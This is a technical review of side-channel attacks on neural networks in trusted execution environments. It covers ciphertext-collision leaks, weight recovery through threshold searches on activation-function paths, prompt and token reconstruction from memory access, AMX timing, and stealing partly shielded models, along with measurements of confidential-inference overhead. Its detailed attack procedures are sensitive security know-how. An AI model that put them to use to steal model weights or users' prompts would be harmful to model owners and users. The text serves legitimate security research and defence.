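Some owners both train and run a network inside the TEE. Yuan and colleagues attacked both the forward and the backward pass of training on the digit task. They trained a surrogate on the recovered images, labeled by querying the victim, and measured its fidelity. The ranges cover the three levels of knowledge.

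| Software | Pass | Same prediction | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Forward | 71–82% | 97–99.6% |
| PyTorch | Backward | 30–40% | 68–77% |
| TensorFlow | Forward | 61–70% | 82–90% |
| TensorFlow | Backward | 45–55% | 97% |

The researchers conclude that the forward pass leaks more on both measures. Their figures support this for PyTorch but not for TensorFlow, where images from the backward pass produced better surrogates.

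Under PyTorch and TensorFlow, the attacker recovered training images more easily than users' images. With full knowledge and PyTorch, the rates were 82 per cent for training images and 67 per cent for users' images. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised some of its training images. Their division of the data may also explain the gap, because the owner's and the attacker's digits both came from MNIST's training set, while the users' digits came from its test set, which different people wrote. The attacker's digits may therefore have resembled the owner's more than the users'.

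The paper also doesn't explain how an attacker would deal with two problems in preparing for a real training run. Querying a finished network triggers only a forward pass, so the attacker would need another way to record backward passes for known images. The weights also change throughout training, and the attack fails on a network that differs from the one the attacker practised on.

The attack still worked after fine-tuning, a short round of further training after deployment. Fine-tuning changed 79.6 per cent of the weights on average, but recovery rates stayed the same or rose slightly. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the changes, which are often small. An owner therefore can't rely on routine updates to make an attacker's preparation useless.

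### Surrogates and adversarial examples

Surrogates trained on recovered digits reached more than 98 per cent fidelity under both compilers, at every level of knowledge. But fidelity is a poor measure of the leak. In one test, the researchers kept one in every 64 memory writes from a late layer, and the share of recovered digits with the right prediction fell to 47 per cent, yet the surrogate's fidelity was still 98.9 per cent. A surrogate apparently needs only legible and varied images, because its labels come from the victim.

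With full knowledge, the attacker already has such images and could label them by querying the victim, without recording any ciphertext. The leak matters more when the attacker has no images of some classes. Yuan and colleagues say that an attacker who relies on queries alone could reach at most 50 per cent fidelity with partial knowledge and 0 per cent with zero knowledge. The 50 per cent limit is reasonable, but 0 per cent is too low, because a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 will still label a 9 as one of them. A surrogate trained on those labels would learn something about how the victim divides up images, and random guessing among five classes would already score 20 per cent.

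Collecting enough inputs could also be slow. Yuan notes in the thesis that training a network often takes tens of thousands of images, so an attacker would have to repeat the attack that many times and might be noticed. This is less of a problem for a host that records a training run, since the owner feeds in all the images anyway.

In the last experiment, the researchers used the surrogates to create adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a network fail. The attacker computes the changes on the surrogate, whose weights are known, and then tries the altered images on the victim. They compared this with a black-box attack applied directly to the victim.

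| Victim | Attacker's knowledge | Any wrong answer: black-box / surrogate | Chosen wrong answer: black-box / surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Full | 0% / 38% | 0% / 32% |
| Digits | Partial | 0% / 34% | 0% / 30% |
| Digits | Zero | 0% / 22% | 0% / 22% |
| Chest X-rays | Zero | 19% / 98% | 0% / 12% |

The target answer was "0" for digits and "benign" for X-rays. Making the X-ray network fail was easy, but making it classify a diseased chest as benign was hard, probably because the attacker has to hide every sign of disease.

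The increase from 0 to about 30 per cent for digits looks large because the comparison is uneven. Each attack could query the network it was attacking at most 20 times, but one query to the surrogate can reveal how every pixel affects the answer, while a label-only victim returns just a label. Yuan and colleagues did not test a surrogate trained without the ciphertext, on the attacker's own images and the victim's labels, which would have been a fairer comparison.

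### Emulated and recorded traces

All the results above come from emulated traces, which the researchers logged as in *HyperTheft*. For the five remaining set-ups, all with Vision Transformers, they used the coarser CipherLeaks tool, which records only the last writes to a page of memory.

The coarser traces gave clearly worse results. Under Glow, the victim made the same prediction for 58 to 67 per cent of the recovered digits, 52 per cent of the X-rays (with partial knowledge) and 78 per cent of the faces. The right-picture rates were about 38, 26 and 51 per cent respectively. These rates are well above chance, so the attack doesn't depend on seeing every write. However, the network and the tool both changed, so either could have caused the drop.

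PyTorch did almost as well as Glow in these tests, probably because compilers put related writes close together, often on the same page, where the tool sees only the last one. How much a compiler adds to the leak therefore depends on how closely the host can monitor memory writes.

Dropping writes from the emulated traces had a similar effect. When an attacker with full knowledge saw only every 64th write, the victim network made the same prediction for the recovered digit as for the user's original in 84 per cent of cases using an early layer and 60 per cent using a late layer. Early layers retain more of the original image. As with the weight-stealing experiments, dropping writes at regular intervals doesn't reproduce the effect of a processor's caches.

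### Prompts to language models

*CIPHERSTEAL* reports experiments only on images and video. Yuan and colleagues imply that text could also be recovered, since text and video are both sequences and they describe video as technically harder. But video gave their weakest results. Yuan's thesis does recover sentences, but from the cache activity of a spell checker rather than from ciphertext.

The ciphertext attack that comes closest to recovering a language model's input is Relocate-Vote, which compares data from different addresses by moving memory pages on AMD servers. Yan and colleagues report that it leaks information about tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes, when the model's calculations are sparse. They do not claim that it recovers a whole prompt.

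Researchers have recovered whole prompts from Intel TDX machines by other methods. According to *OTRO* (2026), the TDXRay attack reconstructs them with over 90 per cent similarity from table lookups, while the memory stays encrypted. In *SparSEEty* (2026), Jo, Park and colleagues tracked which memory pages a model used. The model saves time by skipping the weights of units whose output is zero, so the pages it reads reveal which units are active. The recovered prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap where 1 is a perfect match.

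That attack needed only a record of which of 100 units in the first layer had nonzero outputs. The attacker, who knows the model's public weights, tries likely next words until one produces the recorded pattern. A ciphertext collision at a ReLU unit can also reveal whether its output is zero. An attacker who could extract these records from ciphertext might therefore be able to reuse Jo and colleagues' method, even on a model that never skips a weight.

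This is a conjecture. The host would have to match each record to the right unit, and the model would need an activation function that produces many exact zeros, which many current language models do not have. Even then, 16-byte blocks and caches would hide some of the zeros.

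## Experiments on leaks through page accesses, timing and table lookups

Encryption that changed with every write would hide repeated values, but the host could still watch which parts of memory a program uses and how long it takes. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald, Ryan and Van Bulck used such observations to recover the first-layer weights of a small network in a real SGX enclave, most of them to several decimal places. Researchers had believed that networks ran in constant time, in which case these observations would reveal little about the weights.

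### What the host can count

The untrusted operating system manages an SGX enclave's memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, so the host can block pages to track when the enclave accesses them. The 2022 attacks on AMD servers also tracked accesses this way. The record is coarse, because a loop that stays within one page leaves a single entry however many times it runs.

The research tool SGX-Step interrupts the enclave after every instruction. According to *AEX-NStep* (2025), this single-stepping lets attackers count the instructions a program executes within each page, whereas previously they could only follow it from page to page.

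The host still can't see which instruction ran, but if the exponential function has a page to itself, the host can see the program enter that page, execute a number of instructions (say, 17) and leave. A layer of 16 units that use this function produces 16 such visits, always in the same order, so the host knows which visit belongs to which unit. The attacker in *HyperTheft* had no such mapping for the trace.

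### An exponential function with eleven exits

Sigmoid, softmax and several other activation functions compute e^x. In the mathematics library that Intel supplies for enclaves, the 32-bit version of this function can take 11 different paths, and the number of instructions it executes depends on the path. The leak comes from the "if" statements that choose the path, not from a lookup table.

Two of the paths are shortcuts. If x is above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number and the function exits after 17 instructions. If x is below about −103.97, the result rounds to zero and the function exits after 18. Inputs between these thresholds mostly take longer because the function has to calculate the result.

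An attacker who can choose the network's inputs can search for the point where the path changes. Suppose a unit has one input, a hidden weight w = 0.5 and a hidden offset b = 0.2. The attacker tries a large input, sees the 17-instruction shortcut, tries a smaller one, sees a longer path, and keeps halving the gap until the change turns up at an input of 177.04. A second search, among negative inputs, finds the other threshold at −208.34. This gives two equations:

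177.04w + b = 88.72

−208.34w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 385.38w = 192.69, so w = 0.5. Putting this back into either equation gives b = 0.2.

A unit with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, the n weights and the offset, so the attacker needs at least n + 1 equations. For each equation, the attacker sets all but one input to small random values and searches along the remaining input. The equations must include at least two different thresholds. If the threshold were 88.72 in every equation, a unit with all weights at zero and an offset of 88.72 would satisfy them all.

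Because the thresholds are known values other than zero, they also reveal the scale of the weights, which ReLU keeps hidden.

### Recovering the first layer

The victim network predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs and runs on TensorFlow Microlite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices. Its first hidden layer has 100 units, so it has 1,100 weights and 100 offsets. The units use the exponential function as their activation function. The attacker has administrator rights on the machine, knows the program and the network's structure, and can submit any input. The attack requires neither physical access nor the network's answers.

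The table shows how the error fell as Spielman and colleagues lengthened each search. Their figures are interpreted here as fractions, as implied by their claim of an average error below 1 per cent.

| Steps per search | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27% | about 15,600% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.04% | 15% |
| 55 | 0.04% | 15% |

Each step takes one run of the network. With 100 units, 12 unknowns per unit and 20 steps per unknown, the attack needs 24,000 runs. A short calibration to find each weight's sign and a suitable starting point adds some more. A sample log in the paper shows 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that speed, 24,000 runs would take about four and a half hours.

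The headline result of 20 queries per weight applies to the average parameter. With that many queries, at least one parameter was still badly wrong, and an attacker who wanted a usable copy would do better with 30 search steps. Steps beyond 30 hardly help, probably because rounding errors in solving the equations then matter more than the precision of the search. Using three extra equations per unit reduced the largest error by 28 per cent at 25 steps.

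Spielman and colleagues compare their attack with an older method that needs about 100 queries per parameter and the network's confidence scores. Their attack uses fewer queries and no scores, but it recovers one layer of a network that predicts a number, whereas the older method imitates a whole classifier.

Few networks use a bare exponential as an activation function, so the researchers also attacked a network with sigmoid units, which had learned to multiply two numbers. TensorFlow's sigmoid code also has shortcuts, returning 1 immediately for inputs above about 16.62 and using a simpler formula below −9. By searching for these thresholds, they recovered the first layer with an average error of 7 per cent after 20 steps and 0.2 per cent after 25. The leak therefore doesn't depend on an unusual activation function, although the number of steps varies between networks.

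### Why deeper layers are harder

The attacker chooses the inputs to the first layer but not to the second. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can work backwards to an input that makes this layer produce the desired values, but only if the layer can produce them. The sigmoid network's first layer has four units, each with an output between 0 and 1. If the next layer's weights are smaller than 1, the four products add up to less than 4, so the sum can hardly reach a threshold of 16.62.

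The exponential function has six more thresholds between about −1.04 and 1.04, which are easier to reach. But they lie symmetrically around zero, and the instruction count is the same on both sides, so the attacker doesn't learn whether the sum was positive or negative. For one unit in the second layer, Spielman and colleagues found 35 usable points for only five unknowns but still couldn't solve for the weights because they didn't know the signs.

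A program that scales its inputs to a small range also keeps large values from reaching the first layer. In the sample log, the attacker had to submit inputs of 1,000 or 10,000 to trigger the shortcuts. An image network that converts every pixel to a number between 0 and 1 would never pass such values to its first layer. The recovery therefore depended on the victim accepting extremely large inputs, which a service could refuse.

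### A survey of other frameworks

Spielman and colleagues also examined the compiled code of other machine-learning software for paths that depend on the input. They attacked only TensorFlow Microlite, so the other rows of the table show where an attack might be possible.

| Software | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, compiled without optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
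| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, default settings | No leak | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | No leak | Leaks | No leak | No leak |
| TensorFlow on a processor | No leak | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| PyTorch | No leak | Not applicable | Leaks | No leak with vector instructions |

The entry for TensorFlow's exponential is doubtful. According to the paper's text, this function calls the standard Linux math library, and the paper elsewhere describes that library's exponential as highly dependent on the input.

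Any safety in the code is accidental. The larger frameworks use vector instructions, which run badly if the code branches, so their programmers avoided branches for speed. The same ReLU source code produces a visible jump at one compiler setting and none at another.

PyTorch's softmax also shows how a host might undo such protection. The code checks whether the processor supports vector instructions and uses a leaky version if it does not. In an SGX enclave, that check usually goes through the host, which could falsely report that the instructions are unsupported.

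### ReLU branches and the class of an image

*PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that branches can expose users' data. It studied the ReLU code in Torch, the predecessor of PyTorch, which overwrote a number with zero only if it was not positive. An observer of the program's memory accesses could tell for each unit whether the number was overwritten.

The attacker submits up to 10,000 labelled images, records the pattern of branches in the last ReLU layer for each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the pattern. On new images, the classifier identified the right class 97 per cent of the time for handwritten digits and 71 per cent for CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 99 and 79 per cent for the victim networks. The attack reveals only the class of an image, but for a network that diagnoses diseases, this would disclose the diagnosis. The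 accuracy figures are a best case for the attacker because the experiment assumed a complete record of memory addresses.

Grover and colleagues removed the branches with a conditional move, an instruction that either copies a value or keeps the old one, without a jump. Their tool finds the branches in Torch automatically, and the complete system slowed 11 networks by an average of 17 per cent. They classed sigmoid and tanh as safe because the formulas contain no branches, but Spielman and colleagues' result shows that checking the formulas was not enough.

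### Which token a model looks up

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers by reading a row of an embedding table. The row number identifies the token, so anyone who learns which address was read can identify the token.

*Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an SGX enclave on a 3rd Gen Xeon server. The table had 256 rows of 64 numbers and was modelled on those in recommendation systems, where a row might represent a product a customer bought. A program on another core filled parts of the shared cache with its own data, waited for the lookup, and measured which data had become slow to read because the enclave had pushed it out. The correct row stood out clearly in the average of ten measurements.

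The test covered 25 sections of the cache, not the whole table. The attacker also knew the table's physical address and when the lookup began, both of which a malicious operating system could find out. Umar and colleagues argue that a language model's tokens would leak in the same way, but did not test this.

*I Know What You Said* (2025) reconstructs prompts and answers from the cache activity of language models running without a TEE. Running most of the model on a GPU doesn't prevent this if the token embedding lookup stays on the CPU. The answer's tokens appear in order because the model produces them one at a time, but the prompt's tokens are processed together, so the attacker has to work out their order.

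The TDXRay attack on Intel TDX targets a different table, which the tokenizer uses to split text into tokens. *OTRO* explains that the attacker first submits known prompts to locate the table's entries in memory, where they stay until the program restarts. Umar and colleagues assume that the user's device does the tokenizing, which would defeat TDXRay but leave the embedding lookup on the server.

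Large embedding rows make it easier for the host to identify tokens. A row of 1,024 32-bit numbers takes up 4,096 bytes, the size of one page, and Umar and colleagues give a typical range of 768 to 8,192 numbers per row. For many models, a record of page accesses should therefore come close to identifying the token without cache measurements.

The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) finds no systematic study of leaks in TEEs from a language model's attention patterns, from the stored results it reuses for later tokens, or from speculative decoding, in which a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them.

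A program can hide the lookup by reading the entire table every time, which is quick for small tables and very slow for large ones. Oblivious RAM, which moves data to new places after each access, made the lookups for a 256-token prompt about 200 times slower. Umar and colleagues prefer to calculate each row with hash functions and a small neural network, so that the program accesses the same memory addresses for every token. With this method, GPT-2, an older language model, ran 2 to 5 per cent slower than without protection, and its predictions were about as good after some retraining.

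### Matrix instructions that run faster on zeros

All of these leaks come from code around the matrix arithmetic, but *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the arithmetic itself. The leak is in Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit that Intel added to its server processors with the 4th Gen Xeon to multiply blocks of numbers quickly. A program with 1,000 multiplications ran the same instructions each time, but took an average of 54,005 clock cycles when the blocks contained no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zero, and 38,747 when all the numbers were zero. The researchers suspect that the unit skips some of the work for zeros.

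In this attack, an ordinary user sends inputs and times the responses. Each test compares a random pattern of zero and nonzero inputs with the same pattern after the zeros and nonzeros are swapped. A nonzero input takes extra time only if it meets a nonzero weight, so the slower pattern has more nonzero inputs that meet nonzero weights. Comparing many pairs shows which weights are zero. For a single-layer network with 64 weights, 60 per cent of the guesses were correct after five minutes and all were correct after 50 minutes.

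*THOR* (February 2025) claims that SGX would not stop its attack. This is plausible, since a program in an enclave would use the same matrix unit, but the paper describes no run inside an enclave, so it does not demonstrate an attack on a TEE. The attack is also slow. At about 77 weights an hour, it would take a year and a half to cover a layer with a million weights, and it would reveal only which weights are zero.

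The measurements still show that constant-time code, which uses a fixed sequence of instructions and addresses, can vary in running time, so a programmer can't remove this leak by eliminating branches. Dizani and colleagues suggest keeping the matrix unit constantly active, because the differences are easy to measure only after it has been idle. Keeping it active increased power use by 2.6 to 12.3 per cent.

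### Recovering a network's structure

The attack on activation functions assumes that the attacker knows the network's structure. Park and colleagues recover that structure from SGX enclaves by recording how long each instruction takes and which page it runs on. The attacker learns little from a single timing, because most instructions take similar times and the interruptions add noise. The page records let the attacker line up 50 runs for each victim and average their timings.

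A neural network then assigns each stretch of timings to a function in the machine-learning library, and a statistical model traces the path within that function. The order of the functions reveals each layer's type, and the number of loop repeats reveals its size. For example, the loop that adds offsets in a fully connected layer runs once per output, so three repeats mean three outputs.

Park and colleagues trained these tools on 300 randomly generated networks and tested them on 100 others. On average, the tools recovered 97.3 per cent of each network's structural details in the Darknet library, 96.4 per cent in TensorFlow Lite and 93.6 per cent in ONNX Runtime. They always got the number of layers right, but got the size of max-pooling windows right only 58 to 72 per cent of the time. The attack doesn't recover any weights.

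Knowing a model's structure helps an attacker make adversarial examples. Images altered using a surrogate with LeNet's recovered structure fooled the victim LeNet model 58 per cent of the time, compared with at most 34 per cent for images made with surrogates of other structures.

These experiments ran on a Core i7-10700, a desktop processor with the original SGX encryption. That encryption uses counters that would defeat *HyperTheft*, but they did not prevent these leaks.

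### Comparison with the ciphertext leak

| What leaks | What the attacker must see | What the experiments recovered | Whether careful coding removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ciphertext | Encrypted memory over time | Surrogates that do the same task, and approximate inputs | Not if the code is merely constant-time |
| Paths through activation functions | Pages and instruction counts, for chosen inputs | First-layer weights, nearly exact | Yes, with branch-free code |
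| ReLU branches | Memory addresses | The class of an input | Yes, with branch-free code |
| Table lookups | Cache or page activity | The row, and so the token | Yes, but some methods are very slow |
| AMX timing | Response times | Which weights are zero | No, the hardware has to stay active |
| Instruction timings | The time and page of each instruction | The network's structure | Mostly no |

On Intel machines, a host needs physical access to read ciphertext but can record page accesses and instruction counts with software alone. More people can therefore use these leaks than can read the ciphertext.

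The ciphertext attack on weights covers the whole network and requires no queries, but it produces only an imitation. The attack on activation functions needs thousands of queries to recover one layer's exact parameters. Spielman and colleagues suggest fixing the recovered layer in a surrogate model and training the rest on the victim model's outputs. Nobody has tested how much this would save.

Intel offers a partial defence called AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave react to interruptions and disrupts single-stepping. It would stop the host from counting instructions exactly, but not from seeing page faults. Enclaves have to opt in, and Park and colleagues report that Gramine, Occlum and most other popular tools for building enclaves don't support it yet. They also doubt that branch-free code would stop their own attack, because the attack identifies functions from long sequences of timings.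 A loop over 1,000 outputs has to run 1,000 times unless the program pads every layer to a common size.

On a machine with deterministic encryption, code that hides addresses can still leak through ciphertext. A ReLU that uses a conditional move has no visible branch, but it still writes the same zeros to memory. Reading a whole embedding table to hide one row could create a new leak. If the program stores its result after each row but changes it only at the row it wants, the ciphertext of that result changes at the secret position, as it does in a conditional swap. Umar and colleagues protect addresses and branches but do not test for this kind of leak. A programmer would have to check both the addresses and the stored values.

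## Measurements of what shielding a whole model costs

Designers began to shield only parts of networks because running a whole network in a TEE was slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at about 50 times. The figure comes from Slalom, a 2018 system that sent a network's matrix arithmetic out of the TEE to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

Grover and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 17 per cent in the same year, far below the 50-fold figure, probably because the two figures have different baselines. A 50-fold slowdown makes sense if the unshielded network runs on a GPU, but a 17 per cent slowdown makes sense only if the unshielded network runs on the same kind of processor as the enclave.

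### Why early enclaves were slow

A network with 400 MB of weights did not fit in the protected memory of early SGX processors. When the program needed a page that wasn't there, the processor had to encrypt another page, move it out to ordinary memory, bring in the missing one, decrypt it and check that nobody had altered it.

This arrangement works badly for neural networks because every run reads the weights in the same order. If the system always removes the page that has gone unused for longest, the first layers have left protected memory by the time the run reaches the last ones, and the next run has to fetch them again. All 400 MB then move in and out on every run, which is about 98,000 pages in each direction.

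Leaving the enclave also took time. An enclave has to hand control to the operating system to read a file. The processor saves the enclave's state and clears its caches, so the program resumes with empty ones. Every missing page also forced such an exit.

Losing the GPU mattered at least as much, for reasons unrelated to encryption. A language model reads all its weights to produce each token, so memory speed limits how fast it can answer. One current Xeon processor can read about 300 GB a second from its memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured about 3,200 GB a second on Nvidia's B300 GPU.

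Newer hardware has removed most of these obstacles. Enclaves can now hold hundreds of gigabytes, Intel's AMX unit speeds up matrix arithmetic, and Nvidia sells GPUs that work as TEEs.

### Language models on Intel processors

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich, reports the most thorough measurements on ordinary processors. The team ran whole Llama2 models from Meta inside SGX and TDX, with hardware and some support from Intel. They used Gramine, a software layer that lets unmodified programs run in an enclave and handles some system calls without leaving it.

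On one 32-core Xeon, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128, SGX had an overhead of 4.8 to 6.2 per cent compared with the same machine without protection. TDX had an overhead of 5.5 to 10.7 per cent, partly because it needs a virtual machine, which adds 1.8 to 5.4 per cent even without protection. For five other models with six to eight billion weights, the overhead was between 3.1 and 13.1 per cent.

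These figures describe typical tokens. Chrapek and colleagues left about 0.64 per cent of samples, a little under one token per answer, out of their latency plots as outliers. They attribute these outliers to variable delays in memory encryption. Encryption also seems to cause much of the average overhead, since the steps that lost the most time were those that move a lot of data. Processing many requests together reduces the overhead, because the program can use each weight several times after reading it. With 8-bit weights, TDX's overhead fell from 9–11 per cent to 6 per cent or less at 64 requests.

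When a model needed two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, and SGX's to as much as 230 per cent. Data that passes between the processors goes through another encryption unit, and both TEEs handle memory placement badly, so a processor often has to fetch data from its neighbour's memory. Llama2 with 70 billion weights took more than 200 milliseconds per token, mainly because of the time needed to read its weights rather than because of protection. At 16 bits per weight the model occupies 140 GB, which two such processors need about 230 milliseconds to read at full speed.

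Chrapek and colleagues did not run a language model on a processor with SEV-SNP. They expect results close to TDX's, because the two designs work similarly and had similar overheads in earlier benchmarks.

### How a confidential GPU protects data

A confidential GPU works together with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Neither can read the other's protected memory, so data has to cross a link that the host can observe. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how this works on Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the company's Hopper generation:

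1. When the GPU starts, it and the driver in the virtual machine agree on secret keys.
2. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it, checks that nobody has changed it, and stores the result in its own protected memory.

Results return by the same route. The encryption uses a counter that increases with each transfer, so the same data sent twice produces different ciphertext. Because a link carries data in order, it needs only one counter per channel and direction, whereas the original SGX needed one for every line of memory.

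A firewall keeps the host out of the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read roughly 4.2 million register positions from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, whose meaning Nvidia has not published. They also found that the host can see some details of the commands sent to the GPU, and that large transfers take measurably longer than small ones. They could not assess the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source.

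NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted. The newer Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200 and B300, can encrypt the traffic between them.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Large server GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. The H100 does not encrypt this memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs its code and data in plaintext to work on them, and that the firewall controls who can read them.

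The HBM in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs is probably unencrypted, though sources disagree. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not examine security. Chrapek and colleagues also expected the new generation to encrypt its HBM, but had no such GPU to test. Yin and Wang describe the memory as firewalled and unencrypted, and *CloakLM* (2026) describes it the same way for both generations. NVIDIA's notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips, unlike HBM, lie outside the processor's package.

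Leaving GPU memory unencrypted helps against the ciphertext side channel. Layers on the GPU keep their running sums and ReLU outputs in memory that contains no ciphertext and that the host cannot read, and the ciphertext on the link changes with every transfer. The attacks in *HyperTheft* and *CIPHERSTEAL* should therefore fail against those layers, although this is an untested inference from the design.

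The virtual machine on the main processor still uses deterministic encryption, and the user's prompt passes through that virtual machine. Forged attestation would also defeat the protection of the whole system.

An attacker who tapped the HBM itself would read the weights directly. Nvidia's threat model excludes this attack, and Gu and colleagues judge that opening the package would probably destroy the chip. The RTX PRO 6000's memory is easier to reach, and Nvidia does not state in its notes whether identical data produces identical ciphertext there. If it does, the leak could return on that card.

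### Measurements on confidential GPUs

Chrapek and colleagues also rented an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, attached to an AMD processor, and found that Llama2 with seven billion weights produced 4.4 to 7.5 per cent fewer tokens per second.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla company, found larger losses in Google's cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models, calculated as a percentage of the lower, confidential throughput. Measured against the unshielded throughput, the losses are 15 and 17 per cent.

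The reported 22 to 28 per cent increase in the wait for the first token needs more caution. With the smaller model, the wait grew from 280 to 341 seconds. This was mostly time in a queue, because requests arrived at ten a second and the same GPU completed at most about 1.5 a second in a separate test.

The Blackwell figures come from two companies that sell confidential computing, Phala (Yin and Wang) and Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid). Most are single runs.

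| GPU | Model | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama2, 7 billion weights | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, one setting changed | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| B200 | Qwen3-8B, default software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
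| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |

The large losses come from communication. On the B300, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, but transfers from the main processor fell from 55 to 11 GB a second. Serving software normally sends small pieces of data while the GPU is computing, but in confidential mode these transfers run one at a time and block the program. Yin and Wang switched off this overlap with a single setting and recovered 57 per cent of the lost throughput.

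The two companies disagree about the rest of the explanation. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One test needed about 185 commands per step, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Yin and Wang tested for a delay of this kind and found none that could explain their losses. Both companies found that software changes recover much of the lost speed.

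The proportional slowdown is larger on faster GPUs. Yin and Wang's software lost about 10 per cent of its performance on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300, because computing took less time but the transfers did not speed up.

### The time for one answer

In the test by Wang and colleagues, each user of Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, received 28.5 tokens a second without protection and 25.2 with it. At those rates, producing the tokens of a 200-token answer takes about 7.9 seconds with protection instead of 7.0.

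Chrapek and colleagues report times well below 200 milliseconds per token for the enclave. The hardware sets a lower limit of about 45 milliseconds, the time it takes to read Llama2's weights (about 14 GB at 16 bits each) at 307 GB a second.

| Where the model runs | Time per token | Time for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H100, unshielded | 35 ms | 7.0 seconds |
| H100, confidential | 40 ms | 7.9 seconds |
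| One Xeon, in an SGX enclave | 45–200 ms | 9–40 seconds |

At the old slowdown of 50 times, the seven-second answer would take almost six minutes.

The table understates the enclave's disadvantage, because the GPU was serving about 50 requests at once and the Xeon only one. Most of the enclave's extra time comes from running on a Xeon instead of a GPU. If its answer took 20 seconds, SGX would account for about one second.

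Chrapek and colleagues found that, at Google's spot prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a slower Xeon with TDX when there were few requests. The Xeon's price advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests, or with longer prompts.

### Where cost still favours partial shielding

For a model that fits on one confidential GPU, speed is no longer a good reason to leave part of it unshielded. The same is true for models of roughly ten billion weights or fewer on a recent Xeon, if users can accept CPU speed. An owner who loses 5 or even 20 per cent of throughput can usually recover it by adding hardware.

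The case for shielding a whole model is less clear when the model is spread over several machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB a second without protection. Older GPUs such as Nvidia's A100 have no confidential mode, so their owners have to either run the whole model on the main processor or expose part of it on the GPU.

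The slowdown matters most on phones and other small devices. Their owners can't add a server GPU, and Zhang and colleagues consider whole-model shielding impractical there because the TEE computes too slowly. They rely on a 50-fold figure from Slalom, which is weak evidence for a current phone because Slalom's experiments used Intel SGX. The newer measurements don't cover phones either, and the improvements they show came from server hardware.

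## Attack benchmarks on networks that are only partly shielded

Partial shielding saves time because most of the network runs outside the enclave, where the host can read it. Designers who chose it assumed that the exposed weights reveal little more than the network's answers do. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2024 benchmark and found it false for all five kinds of system they attacked.

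### Five ways to choose the shielded part

The researchers reviewed 15 systems that divide a network between a TEE and a graphics processor. They set aside three that do not try to prevent model stealing, one that needs two TEEs to check each other, and one that makes the network much less accurate. The other ten use five ways of choosing the shielded part, and the researchers tested one system for each:

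- DarkneTZ shields deep layers, the ones nearest the output. In the test it shielded only the last layer, which assigns the class.
- Serdab shields shallow layers, the ones nearest the input. In the test it shielded the first four.
- Magnitude shields the weights with the largest absolute values, wherever they are in the network. In the test these were the top 1 per cent.
- SOTER shields layers picked at random from the middle of the network, 20 per cent of them in the test. It multiplies the exposed layers by a number to conceal their values.
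- ShadowNet shields the non-linear layers, such as ReLU, which have no weights of their own. The convolution layers run on the graphics processor in disguise, with their filters shuffled and their matrices transformed.

These settings follow the papers that introduced the systems.

### Copying exposed weights into a public model

Few owners train a network from random weights. Most download a public model that somebody has already trained on a large collection of images or text, and fine-tune it on their private data. An attacker can download the same public model, and the attack has four steps:

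1. Work out the victim's structure from the exposed part, and choose a public model with the same structure or an equivalent one.
2. Overwrite the public model's weights with the victim's wherever the victim's are exposed. The positions of the shielded weights keep their public values.
3. Query the victim with a number of images below 1 per cent of its training set, and train the surrogate on the labels that come back.
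4. For membership inference, show the surrogate an image and judge from its confidence scores whether the victim trained on it.

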